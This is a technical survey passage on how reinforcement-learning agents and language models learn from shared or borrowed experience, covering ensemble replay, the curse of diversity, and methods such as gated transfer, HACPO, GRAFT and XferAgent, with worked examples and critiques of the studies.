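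These passive agents generally matched the active agent when they could collect extra data equal to 10% of the original buffer. With 1%, training was sometimes less stable than with none. An adaptive version collected data only when the world model's errors were much larger on the agent's current behaviour than on the buffer. It needed 5.67% extra data on average, ranging from none in two tasks to about 20% in another.

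That average leaves out the test episodes used to decide when to collect data. The agent played four of them every 5,000 steps, or 800 in a million-step run. In two of the tasks, each episode lasts 500 steps, so the tests add up to 400,000 steps, about seven times the average amount of data added. Less frequent checks would use fewer steps, but the saving in experience is still smaller than one calculated from the 5.67% average alone.

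Data from an agent that explored for its own sake also helped, and twins trained on it mostly did as well as active agents trained on it. But in two difficult tasks, both kinds of agent did much worse than an active agent that had pursued the task reward, because much of the exploration was irrelevant. In the running task, rewarding both exploration and progress worked better than rewarding either alone.

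### Learners that avoid the problem

Fujimoto and colleagues developed an algorithm that can learn from the same data, called batch-constrained Q-learning. It uses a generative model to propose actions similar to those in the buffer, then chooses the one with the highest estimated value. In their shared-buffer test, a passive agent using this method matched or outperformed the acting agent. The transitions therefore contained enough information to learn good behaviour, and the ordinary algorithm did poorly because its value estimates for other actions were wrong.

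Other value-based methods gave mixed results. Ostrovski and colleagues tried a twin that estimated the distribution of returns instead of only their average. This twin matched the active agent in Space Invaders and beat it in Breakout, but was worse or less stable than the ordinary twin in the other two games they tested.

Language models can show a similar gap without any value network. For *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues saved the pairs of answers that a model generated during training, with labels showing which answer was better. Training from the same starting weights on these pairs in their original order reproduced the run. Shuffling the pairs completely gave clearly worse results on three of four datasets, although mild shuffling did no harm. The original order kept the training data close to what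 the model would currently write.

More recent evidence shows that this gap isn't inevitable. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) reports that a model can recover the gains of a reinforcement-learning run by training to make the run's saved answers more likely. A model with 0.6 billion parameters also learned from the saved answers of one with 1.7 billion, and closely matched the results of distillation on two mathematics benchmarks. This training imitates recorded answers and never estimates the value of untried ones, which is probably why it avoids the error that misled the Atari twins.

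## Ten learners with one shared replay buffer

When ten learners pool their experience equally, each contributes a tenth of the data, whereas the passive twin in the tandem experiments contributed none until it was allowed to act. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained groups like this and found that the individual learners usually did worse than a single agent that had gathered the same total amount of data by itself. They call this loss the curse of diversity.

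### One learner plays, ten learn

Researchers call such a group an ensemble and use it mainly to explore. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, a 2016 paper by Osband, Blundell and colleagues, proposed the design that Lin and colleagues later tested on Atari games. An ordinary Q-learning agent explores by taking an occasional random action, which seldom leads it far from its usual route. Osband and colleagues illustrated the problem with a chain of $N$ states that has a large reward at the far end. An agent that explores one step at a time needs at least $99 + 2^{N-11}$ episodes on average to learn the route, which is over 500,000 for a chain of 30.

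The agent has ten value estimators with different random starting weights. It picks one at random for each episode and follows it until the episode ends. If that estimator happens to overrate the far end of the chain, the agent goes there and finds the reward.

In the version that Lin and colleagues tested, the ten estimators are separate learners, each with its own network:

1. At the start of each episode, the system picks one learner at random.
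2. That learner plays the whole episode, and its transitions go into a common replay buffer.
3. At each update, all ten learners train on the same batch, but each computes its own targets.

The single agent used for comparison plays every episode itself. Each ensemble member has a network of the same size and trains on the same number of transitions with the same number of updates, but generates only a tenth of the data.

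Lin and colleagues ran this comparison with Double-DQN on 55 Atari games, for 200 million frames and with five runs per game. They also ran it on four simulated robot tasks from the MuJoCo benchmark, with 30 runs of a million steps for each set-up. In the robot tasks, the learners used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied. Individual members did worse than the single agent in most of the Atari games and in three of the four robot tasks.

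They rescaled each Atari score so that random play counts as 0 and a human player as 1, then averaged the middle half of the results. They show these averages as learning curves, without final figures. For Humanoid, one of the robot tasks, they report a gap of about 3,000 points between SAC alone and a member of the ensemble. But they chose a buffer of 200,000 transitions for the robot tasks, instead of the usual million, because the loss is easier to see with a small buffer.

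### Why a vote can hide weak members

After training, the members of an ensemble can act as a group, by voting on each action in Atari games and averaging their actions in the robot tasks. Lin and colleagues tested each trained ensemble both this way and with one randomly chosen member playing each episode.

Ten mediocre learners can perform like one good one when they vote on each action. Suppose a state has two actions, and each learner picks the better one 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and a coin toss breaks ties, the vote picks the better action 73% of the time. A single agent that is right 70% of the time is therefore more accurate than each learner but less accurate than the group. If all ten made the same mistakes, voting would not help.

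In the Atari experiments, voting improved the ensemble's score in almost every game and often made up for all of its members' loss in performance relative to a single agent. In most of the games where the voting ensemble beat the single agent, its individual members did significantly worse than that agent. Earlier papers often reported only the combined score, which is partly why the members' loss went unnoticed.

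This also casts doubt on the explanation for earlier gains. Osband and colleagues found in 2016 that their agent reached human-level scores 30% faster on average, and they credited better exploration. In Lin's tests, most of the ensemble's advantage came from the vote. The two designs differ, however, because Osband's ten estimators shared their lower layers, which reduces the curse.

Whether the individual or combined score matters depends on the purpose. *Group-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) distinguishes ensemble learning, which is judged by the group's final performance, from group learning, which is judged by whether every agent improves. The individual score is the relevant one for transfer between learners.

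The two scores can also diverge in the opposite direction. *Adapter Thickets* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning makes a language model's single answers more accurate but harms the majority vote over many answers, because a vote can only correct mistakes that most of the answers don't share. The paper addresses this by splitting the training problems among several adapters, small sets of weights added to a model, and training each adapter separately.

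### The p%-tandem test

Replacing one agent with ten changes two things at once. Each learner now gets most of its data from other policies, and the data covers a wider range of states and actions because those policies differ. Lin and colleagues designed a variant of the tandem experiment to isolate the effect of learning from other policies:

1. An active and a passive agent, each with its own network, share one replay buffer.
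2. Before each episode, the system picks the passive agent with probability $p\%$ and the active agent otherwise.
3. The chosen agent plays the episode, and its transitions go into the buffer.
4. Both agents train on the same batches.
5. Test episodes measure each agent separately.

With $p = 10$, the passive agent generates 10% of the data it trains on, as each member of a ten-learner ensemble does, and the active agent generates the other 90%. Both agents train on the same data, so coverage can't explain a difference between them. Setting $p = 0$ gives the original tandem experiment, and $p = 50$ gives an ordinary ensemble of two.

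Across the 55 Atari games, the passive agent did significantly worse than the active one. The gap was about as large as that between a single agent and an ensemble member, and games with a large gap in one comparison tended to have a large gap in the other. This correlation excludes nine games, eight of them because the single agent barely beat random play. The gap shrank when Lin and colleagues raised $p$. When little of an agent's training data is its own, that alone is therefore enough to cause a loss of this size, although other causes may contribute.

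The same results suggest that wider coverage helps. Ensemble members and the passive agent each generate a tenth of their own training data, but the rest of a member's data comes from nine other policies instead of one. That should make learning harder, if anything, yet the ensemble members did better, including on the robot tasks. Lin and colleagues conclude that the extra coverage is probably very beneficial and that the curse hides this benefit. The evidence is indirect because they did not vary coverage while keeping the policies equally different from one another.

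In Lin and colleagues' experiments, an agent learning alone received all the data. The results show that if only one good policy is needed, letting one agent gather all the data usually works better than dividing the playing time among ten. They don't show that ten independent learners would do worse by pooling their data. With the same total budget, each of those learners would get only a tenth of the data, and Lin and colleagues did not train agents on that amount.

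### Larger buffers, fewer learners and shared layers

An Atari buffer of a million transitions holds only the last 2% of a run, and about 100,000 of them come from each member. A larger buffer would hold more of each member's own experience. In the robot tasks, a larger buffer narrowed the gap in Humanoid and Walker, but a gap remained in Ant. It made little difference in three of four Atari games, and in the fourth, Amidar, the gap changed mainly because the single agent got much worse.

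Lin and colleagues also increased the share of each member's training data that came from its own play, without changing who played. Half the time, a member trained on a batch drawn only from its own transitions, which raised its average share from 10% to 55%. This did not reduce the performance loss, even though the gap had disappeared in Ostrovski's experiment when half of the twin's training data was its own.

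The amount of fresh experience may explain the difference. Ostrovski's twin filled a separate buffer by playing extra episodes. A member of Lin's ensemble still played only a tenth of the time, so it had to reuse the same transitions. Each learner normally uses a transition about eight times, because it trains on a batch of 32 after every four steps. Under the new rule, a member used each of its own transitions about 44 times and each of its peers' about four times. A learner can't find out from reused transitions what would happen if it acted on its current, mistaken estimates.

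Using fewer learners and having them share the lower layers of their networks both helped the individual members. Both changes also made the members more alike, which Lin and colleagues measured by how evenly the members' votes were spread, and voting then added less. With three shared layers, individual members did better across the 55 games than members with separate networks, but the combined score did not improve.

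Changing the acting learner at every step instead of every episode did not help, and it left the share of data that each learner had collected itself the same. The performance loss also appeared with learners that estimate the whole distribution of returns. Hiding a random part of the data from each learner made performance worse, possibly because each had less to learn from.

### Learning each other's values

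Shared layers might help for a reason other than similarity between the learners. A layer that serves ten learners has to support ten sets of value estimates, which may lead it to represent the game more usefully. Lin and colleagues tried to keep this benefit without making the learners alike, using a method called Cross-Ensemble Representation Learning (CERL).

Each learner keeps its own network but gets ten outputs instead of one set of value estimates. One output holds its own values, and the other nine learn to predict the values of its peers. Every learner's output for learner $j$'s values trains towards the same target,

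$$y_j = r + \gamma\,\bar Q_j(s', b_j)$$

where $b_j$ is the action learner $j$ would take next and $\bar Q_j$ is a slightly older copy of learner $j$'s own estimate. Suppose the reward is 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$. Learner 1 would go left next and values that at 4, while learner 2 would go right and values that at 6. Learner 1's network then trains one output towards $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$ and another towards $1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$. It uses only the first to choose actions.

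CERL therefore shares value estimates without requiring the receiving learner to adopt them as its own. A peer's mistake can affect the layers beneath the receiver's outputs but doesn't directly enter its targets. In the robot tasks, Lin and colleagues also limited the influence of very large errors so that one unstable learner couldn't disrupt the rest.

In Humanoid, with the small buffer, CERL cut the gap between SAC alone and an individual ensemble member from about 3,000 points to about 500. It also narrowed this gap in Atari games, and with voting or averaging it gave the best results in both sets of tasks. CERL adds at most 5% more weights to the Atari networks, and an ensemble with a similar number of extra weights but no CERL barely improved.

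The benefit may depend on what the extra outputs predict. Lin and colleagues tried two other extra training tasks that don't involve peers, including predicting rewards over shorter periods, and neither gave a clear improvement. They describe these tests as preliminary, with little tuning. CERL also added almost nothing when the learners already shared three layers, as one would expect if both methods work by improving the same layers.

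### Shared replay for actor-critics

Engineers often train several agents with different settings and keep the best one. Since the agents gather data anyway, pooling it requires no extra steps in the environment. Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan (2019), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay*, tried this with agents based on IMPALA, which uses capped importance weights.

The cap can make a learner prefer the wrong action. In an example from the proofs, two actions are worth 2 and 5. The learner picks each half the time, but the source picks the worse one 90% of the time. The better action needs a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$ to make up for its rarity in the data. A cap of 1 cuts this weight to a fifth, so the update treats the better action as if it were worth 1, and the learner shifts towards the action worth 2.

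Mixing in fresh data from the learner's own policy can correct this. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the data is fresh and both policies visit the state equally often, the better action counts as

$$5\alpha + 1(1-\alpha) = 1 + 4\alpha$$

which exceeds 2 once $\alpha$ is above one quarter. The fraction needed rises towards a third as the learner comes to favour the better action, because the cap then removes more of its weight. It is also higher in states that the source visits more often than the learner does.

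In practice, less fresh data was enough. On DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, learning was stable with one fresh transition for every seven from the buffer. Performance fell sharply when all the data came from the buffer.

Even with fresh data, ten agents with different settings that shared a buffer did worse than agents that used no replay, and raising the cap did not help. Schmitt and colleagues therefore added a rule for rejecting data. In each state, the learner compares its own policy with the policy that the capped weights would make it evaluate, and ignores the transition if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is too large. The rule uses the probabilities of all the actions in that state, not just the one the source took, because rejecting transitions by their action would introduce another bias.

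With this rule, sharing helped. On DMLab-30, the median score rose from 95.4% to 97.2% of human performance. On 57 Atari games, Schmitt and colleagues trained nine agents with different settings and reported the score of the best one at each point in training. After 50 million steps per agent, the median score was 233% of human performance with separate buffers and 370% with a shared one.

Each group of nine had taken 450 million steps in total, so the comparison is fair to someone who needs to train nine agents anyway. Sharing compares less favourably if the right settings are already known. A single agent with a previously tuned schedule reached 431% after 200 million steps, while the sharing group reached 423% after 540 million, or 60 million per agent.

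The different baselines help reconcile this result with the curse of diversity. Schmitt and colleagues compared sharing with agents that each had a ninth of the data, while Lin and colleagues compared it with one agent that had all of it, so sharing can help in the first comparison and still harm in the second. The DMLab agents also had more of their own data than Lin's learners. With ten agents, one eighth of a learner's training data was its own fresh experience and a tenth of the rest was also its own, for a total of about 21% even before it rejected anything.

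### Keeping the policies close

Rejecting distant data protects a learner but wastes the steps that produced it. More recent work tries to keep the policies from drifting apart. Shitanda, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, studied groups of one leader and five followers, which learned to control simulated robots in 24,576 parallel copies of each task. The leader learns from its own data and the followers' data. An earlier method, SAPG, doesn't limit how far the followers can move away from the leader. Shitanda and colleagues also train each follower to imitate the leader's better actions, and they reward followers for behaving differently from one another.

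The table shows average scores on six hand and arm tasks after a total of 20 billion steps across all the policies, with five runs per method. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | One policy (PPO) | Six policies, no limit (SAPG) | Six policies, kept close |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ShadowHand | 10,661 | 12,882 | 13,762 |
| AllegroHand | 10,439 | 11,989 | 14,421 |
| Regrasping | 0.76 | 37.20 | 37.44 |
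| Reorientation | 1.04 | 38.79 | 43.75 |
| Throwing | 15.69 | 22.51 | 21.69 |
| Reorientation with two arms | 1.41 | 5.11 | 35.30 |

Keeping the policies close made no significant difference in regrasping or throwing. Where it helped, the followers in SAPG had often drifted far from the leader. In ShadowHand, a quarter of the way through training, the effective sample size was only 2% of the number of transitions under SAPG, compared with 76% to 94% with the limit, depending on its strength. These runs with the limit left out the reward for distinct behaviour and also beat SAPG, so the limit helped by itself.

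Unlike in Lin's experiments, one policy given all the data did worse than the groups. Shitanda and colleagues explain that thousands of copies of one policy produce similar trajectories, so the policy learns little from the additional data. SAPG's leader also weights its own data and one follower's equally at each update, so its own data makes up about half of the effective total. Both differences favour sharing, but the experiments don't separate their effects.

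### A common buffer with combined actions

In the *Comparative Study of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Algorithms in Parameterized Action Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), the agents in a group combine their choices into one action, so each step adds one transition to their shared buffer, however many agents there are. The study tested SAC and two related methods, Greedy Actor-Critic and Truncated Quantile Critics. The table shows average returns over ten runs in Goal, a simplified football task where returns closer to zero are better.

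| Method | One agent | Three agents | Five agents | Ten agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Greedy Actor-Critic | −8.551 | −7.914 | −7.885 | −7.893 |
| SAC | −8.200 | −8.239 | −8.268 | −8.188 |
| Truncated Quantile Critics | −8.155 | −8.225 | −8.109 | −8.120 |

Only Greedy Actor-Critic clearly improved, and nearly all of its gain came with the first three agents. The pattern was similar in the other task, a platform game, where the algorithm's return rose from 0.170 with one agent to 0.185 with five or ten. Training time in that game rose from 41 minutes with one agent to six hours with ten.

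Every run lasted 5,000 episodes, regardless of group size. The total amount of data may still have differed, because episodes can vary in length and the study doesn't report the number of steps. Larger groups also used more computation, since each agent has its own networks to train.

The training times also raise doubts about the single-agent baselines, which came from the researchers' earlier work. Three agents using Truncated Quantile Critics took 13 minutes to train in Goal, while one agent took 27. A group should take longer under the same conditions, so the code, the hardware or the number of updates may have differed. The significance tests compare the group versions of the three methods with each other, not with single agents.

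The study reports no scores for individual agents, so it can't show whether they suffered from the curse of diversity. It is also hard to define what share of the data is an agent's own, because every transition records the result of a combined action, which may differ from what any single agent would have done.

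## Language models that exchange solutions during training

Language models that train side by side can exchange their answers to the same prompts. In May 2026, Liu and colleagues presented Mutual Reinforcement Learning, a framework in which different models share these answers or information about them while each keeps its own network.

### Learning from a group of answers

Most of the experiments described below build on group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that needs no value network. For each prompt, the model writes a group of $K$ answers, and a program gives each a reward $r_i$, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of answer $i$ measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

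$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of five answers is right, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the right answer gets an advantage of 2 and each wrong answer gets −0.5.

If all five answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This happens often with hard problems. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row.

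When one model fails every attempt at a problem, another model may have solved it. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Beyond What You Sample*, trained two small models separately and examined the prompts that one of them had failed on all eight attempts. SmolLM3-3B solved 47.9% of the prompts that Qwen3-1.7B had failed, and Qwen3-1.7B solved 18.7% of those that SmolLM3-3B had failed.

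### Three ways to use a peer's answers

Liu and colleagues compared three ways of sharing:

- Pooled answers: the learner trains on its peers' answers as well as its own, and calculates advantages across the whole pool.
- Pooled scores: the learner trains only on its own answers, but uses its peers' scores to help calculate the advantages.
- Gated transfer: if all the learner's answers are wrong and a peer has a right one, the learner also trains to reproduce that peer's answer.

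Gated transfer adds a term to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,g\,\big(-\log \pi(y^*|x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^*$ is a correct answer from a peer, and $\pi(y^*|x)$ is the probability that the learner would give that answer. The gate $g$ is 1 if the learner has failed on every attempt and a peer has succeeded, and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 and averaged the log-probability over the tokens of the answer so that long answers didn't count for more than short ones.

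Suppose learner A gets all five of its answers to a prompt wrong, while peer B gets two of its five right. The table shows what A learns from this prompt.

| Method | What A trains on | Effect on A |
|---|---|---|
| Training alone | Its own 5 answers | None, because every advantage is 0 |
| Pooled answers | All 10 answers | Advantage of 2 for B's right answers and −0.5 for all 8 wrong ones |
| Pooled scores | Its own 5 answers | Advantage of −0.5 for each |
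| Gated transfer | Its own 5 answers and one of B's right ones | B's answer becomes more likely |

With pooled scores, A learns to avoid its five wrong answers but gets no example of a right one. A's update would be the same if B had found two other solutions. The pooled advantage also had a mixing factor of only 0.2 in the experiments, so each of A's five answers would get an advantage of about −0.1, before a further adjustment for length.

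Training A on pooled answers also requires importance weights. Because the models split text into different tokens, Liu and colleagues add up B's log-probabilities within each word and divide the total evenly among A's tokens for that word. For example, if B splits "algorithm" into three tokens with log-probabilities of −1.0, −0.5 and −0.3, and A splits it into two, each of A's tokens gets −0.9.

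The weights show how poorly some models match. Liu and colleagues averaged the weight over each answer and checked whether the average was between 0.8 and 1.2, the range their training allows. About 11% of answers passed from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell outside that range, compared with 70% of answers passed from Qwen3-4B to Phi-4-mini, a model from another family.

### Results with two small models

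For the main comparison, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which specialises in mathematics, alongside the general-purpose Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Both trained on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, with five answers per prompt.

Pooling answers helped the stronger model during parts of training but made learning harder for the weaker one, and average accuracy fell. Results were much worse without the correction for B's probabilities. The mathematics model ended at 58% instead of 69%. The other model peaked at about 54%, then gradually fell to 46%, staying below the corrected version.

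Pooling scores gave results close to those of training alone, and slightly better by the end. Gated transfer did best, raising accuracy over the untrained models by 17.9 points for the mathematics model and 25.3 points for the other. Training alone raised accuracy by 16.9 and 21.5 points.

Sharing therefore added 1.0 and 3.8 points. Liu and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the 1.0-point gain could easily be due to chance, and it isn't clear how much the 3.8-point gain would vary between runs.

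The gate also opened rarely. In a batch of 256 prompts, it opened on nine for the mathematics model and seven for the other. On another 61 prompts, neither model found a right answer, so there was nothing to transfer. If the learner has a probability $p$ of solving a problem and its peer has a probability $q$, the gate opens with probability

$$(1-p)^K\,\big[1-(1-q)^K\big]$$

With $K = 5$ and $q = 0.4$, this is 54% when $p = 0.1$ and 3% when $p = 0.5$, so the learner borrows less as it improves. Gated transfer also adds little computation, since the borrowed answers in that test added less than 1% to the tokens the models had generated. Pooling answers requires each learner to score all of its peers' answers, which roughly doubles the number of tokens to process.

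An answer can pass the check despite bad reasoning, because the program compares only the final result. This matters most for multiple-choice questions. If three models guessed at random among four options, the gate would open for each of them on about 22% of prompts. For a group of three Qwen models, it opened on 9% of MATH prompts but 31% of prompts from HellaSwag, which asks for the best of four endings to a story. Some of the transferred answers may therefore have been lucky guesses.

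Liu and colleagues also tested gated transfer with other groups of models, on MATH and six sets of general-knowledge and reasoning questions. The largest gains came when Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-3B trained together, which on several of the sets raised scores by 10 to 30 points over training alone. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the models exploring different solutions. But the tests counted a correct answer as wrong if it wasn't in the required format, and several models scored poorly before training. One model may have learned the format from the other, which would raise its score without improving its reasoning.

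### Random noise and mismatched solutions

Pooled scores might help simply by disturbing training a little, even if they contain no useful information. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained each model alone but added random noise to the average that each answer is compared with. These models did worse than both models with pooled scores and models trained alone without noise. So random disturbance doesn't explain the result, although the noise may have been stronger than the changes that pooling makes.

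They also shuffled the peers' scores between prompts, without training any models on the result. For the two Qwen models, real pooled scores reversed the sign of a learner's advantage on 8% to 10% of prompts, while shuffled scores did so on 29% to 31%. Real scores fit the prompts better, as one would expect if both models find the same problems hard, but that alone doesn't show that using peers' scores helps a model learn.

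In another control, for gated transfer, Liu and colleagues measured the average probability per token that the learner assigned to a peer's correct solution, and compared it with the same measure for that peer's correct solution to a different problem. For the mathematics model, the average was about 72% for the matching solution and 66% for the mismatched one. For the other model, it was 79% and 71%.

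This shows that the transferred solution is relevant to the prompt, but even a wrong answer to the right problem would probably look more likely than a solution to another problem. No model trained on the mismatched solutions, so the control can't show whether the accuracy gain depends on matching solutions to problems.

### Correcting for differences between models

Pooling can work much better with stronger corrections. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* describes HACPO, a method that pools every answer but adjusts for how skilled each model is. Suppose model A solves 30% of a batch and model B solves 60%. When HACPO calculates the average score it compares A's answers against, it halves B's scores because A is expected to do half as well. It also doubles the advantage of B's answers when A learns from them, and halves the advantage of A's answers when B learns from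 them.

HACPO also reduces the weight of answers that the learner is unlikely to give. After each update on a batch, it narrows the range of allowed weights so peers' answers don't dominate the later updates.

The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. The models that trained alone used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that applies a single importance weight to each answer. With double data, a model generated twice as many answers and received twice as many updates.

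| Model and partner | Untrained | Alone | Alone, double data | Pooled, uncorrected | HACPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.5 | 68.4 | 69.1 | 58.3 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with Qwen3-4B | 78.9 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 69.1 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.8 | 46.7 | 46.5 | 42.5 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 41.2 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 52.6 | 60.1 |
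| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, with Qwen3-4B-Base | 28.9 | 35.1 | 33.4 | 29.4 | 39.0 |

Pooling solutions without corrections was worse than training alone in every case, and it left two models about ten and five points worse than before any training. With HACPO, every model did better than it did alone, even when the model trained alone had twice the data, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gain. In repeated runs of the 1.7B and 4B base models with five random seeds, HACPO's advantage over training alone on one benchmark averaged 3.6 and 2.9 points.

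Jang and colleagues got a different result when they tested HACPO on three other pairs of small models. Their own method, GRAFT, beat training alone by 2.1 points and HACPO by 4.0, so HACPO was about 1.9 points worse than training alone. The gated transfer of Liu and colleagues was about 0.6 points better than training alone. The models and settings differed from those in the original tests, so the corrections in HACPO may need tuning for each pair.

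GRAFT combines a gate with corrections. If all the learner's answers are wrong and the peer has both right and wrong ones, the learner trains on the peer's whole group instead of its own, using the advantages the peer calculated. In the example above, A would train on B's five answers, with an advantage of 1.22 for each right one and −0.82 for each wrong one. Unlike gated transfer, GRAFT also teaches A to avoid B's wrong answers.

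The learner then weights each answer by a compatibility score:

$$s = \exp\big(\bar\ell_{\text{learner}} - \bar\ell_{\text{peer}}\big)$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that each model gives the answer. If the averages are −0.45 for the learner and −0.30 for the peer, the score is 0.86, and the answer counts at 86% of its full weight. If the learner's average is −0.60 instead, the score is 0.74. This is below the usual threshold of 0.8, so the learner ignores the answer, even if it is right. Scores above 1 count as 1.

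In two of the three pairs, both models did at least as well with GRAFT as models that trained alone with four times as many answers per prompt. Jang and colleagues tested each trained model five times, but this measures variation in its answers, not variation between training runs.

Other models exchange feedback instead of solutions. In *Be My Tutor* (2026), two models, each stronger in a different science, train together, and a gate stops a model from giving feedback when it isn't reliable enough. In all three pairs, both models improved in both subjects. When each model instead trained independently on both subjects, three of the six got worse in the subject they had been better at.

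### Different mixes of own and borrowed answers

Borrowing answers without any correction has also worked, at least between copies of the same model. *Sharing is Caring*, a 2025 paper from the company Gensyn, describes training eight copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B for 2,000 rounds on automatically generated puzzles in areas such as arithmetic and logic. In every round, each model trained on eight groups of eight answers, some its own and some borrowed. It treated the borrowed answers as if it had written them.

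The table shows the total reward that all eight models collected during training.

| Own groups per round | Borrowed groups per round | Total reward |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 0 | 562 |
| 6 | 2 | 854 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093 |
| 2 | 6 | 946 |

An equal mix nearly doubled the total reward. With six borrowed groups, the models did worse, and their performance rose and fell sharply during training. The researchers suggest that weaker models' answers hurt the good models, and that the models together added too few new answers to the pool. The passive Atari learner also caught up with its active twin at an equal mix.

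However, the comparison is biased in favour of sharing. Before a model borrowed answers from other models, it discarded any of their groups in which every advantage was zero, whereas models that didn't share trained on all of their own groups. If half of all groups contain something to learn from, a model training alone gets four useful groups out of eight per round. A model with an equal mix gets two useful groups of its own and four borrowed ones, for a total of six.

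Some of the gain may therefore come from filtering. But filtering can't explain why borrowing six groups was worse than borrowing four, since the same calculation gives the model seven useful groups when it borrows six.

Part of the gain may also have come from learning the required format. In early tests, the researchers gave the models a separate reward for correct formatting, but dropped it because the format spread through the group almost immediately. A model training alone would have had to discover the format.

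The same team ran a public trial in which thousands of volunteers trained models on their own computers. These models borrowed answers at random, without filtering. Copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B that shared answers did significantly better than isolated copies after about 175 rounds, but sharing made little difference to Qwen3-0.6B, a stronger model. The researchers think better filtering might have helped it too.

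### Exchanging answers live or saving them for later

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models need to exchange solutions while they are learning. In an offline version, they first trained the two Qwen models separately with GRPO and saved every distinct correct solution. They then fine-tuned each model on the other's solutions. The table shows how many points each version gained over the untrained model.

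| Model | GRPO alone | Gated transfer during GRPO | Fine-tuning on saved solutions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.9 | 17.9 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 21.5 | 25.3 | 14.6 |

The models scored 8.1 and 6.9 points lower after fine-tuning on saved solutions than after training alone. Liu and colleagues attribute the online version's advantage to its gate and to continued reinforcement learning. The gate limits borrowing to prompts the learner can't yet solve, while the offline version also trained the learner on its peer's solutions to problems it could already solve. Continued reinforcement learning keeps the learner close to its own way of reasoning.

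These explanations are plausible, but the two versions differed in several other ways:

- The learning rate for fine-tuning was 20 times higher.
- Fine-tuning used low-rank updates, which train a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.
- Fine-tuning made one pass through the saved solutions, while GRPO made 15 passes through the prompts.
- The offline learner trained on all the saved solutions, including ones from early in its peer's training, while the online learner received at most one per prompt at a time.

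Liu and colleagues ran each version only once. Gaps of seven or eight points are less likely to be due to chance than the one-point gain from gated transfer, but any of these differences could have caused those larger gaps.

It also isn't entirely clear whether the fine-tuning started from the trained models or the original ones. Liu and colleagues say it followed reinforcement learning, which suggests that it started from the trained models and undid about half of one model's gains and a third of the other's. But they also say it recovered only part of the deficit relative to the original models, which would make more sense if it had started from those. In that case, the saved solutions improved both models, but by less than GRPO did.

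A fairer test would use saved solutions without changing the rest of the method. Jang and colleagues came close by running GRAFT with solutions saved from the peers' earlier, separate training runs. The learners gained 1.8 points over training alone, compared with 2.1 points when both models trained together. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on live exchange, and the remaining 0.3 points are too small a difference to show that live exchange helped.

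This suggests that Liu and colleagues' poor offline results had more to do with how the learner used the saved solutions than with how old the solutions were. Learning from saved solutions still counts as offline transfer.

One result does favour training together. In *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, the 1.7B model reached 46.7% alone, 45.2% with a frozen 4B partner, and 49.3% when the partner was also learning. As in the tandem experiments, the benefit may come from using answers produced at many stages of the partner's learning, in which case the two models would not need to learn at the same time.

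### Sharing experience through prompts

Agents built on language models can also share experience without changing any network weights. *XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents exchange short written lessons and add them to their prompts. Because their weights stay fixed, the agents are not learners in the strict sense, but their behaviour can change as the lessons accumulate.

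The system works like this:

1. After each task, an agent turns its attempt into a lesson about what worked or what to avoid, and saves it in its own memory.
2. It sends a version without the original task or final answer to a shared memory. The system merges this with an existing lesson if there is a clear match.
3. For a new task, the system searches the shared memory for relevant lessons, favouring those that other agents have used successfully or that several agents have contributed.
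4. The agent compares these with its own lessons and puts the best few in its prompt.

To judge a lesson, the system looks at the results of other agents that had it in their prompts:

$$\text{score} = \frac{z + \kappa u_0}{n + \kappa}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $z$ is the number of successes, $u_0$ is a starting estimate, and $\kappa$ sets how much that estimate counts. With $u_0 = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 2$, a lesson with six successes in eight tasks scores $(6+1)/(8+2) = 0.7$. An agent then uses 0.7 as its own starting estimate. If the agent fails twice with the lesson, its score for the lesson drops to $(0 + 2 \times 0.7)/(2+2) = 0.35$. The score can't show whether a lesson caused a success, because every lesson in the prompt gets the same credit.

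Li and colleagues tested the system on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools; ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks; and MBPP, a set of short programming problems.

| Test | Language model | Tasks | Solved without memory | Solved with XferAgent |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GAIA | GPT-5.6 Luna | 301 | 48.2% | 52.2% |
| GAIA | Qwen3-Next-80B | 301 | 27.6% | 29.6% |
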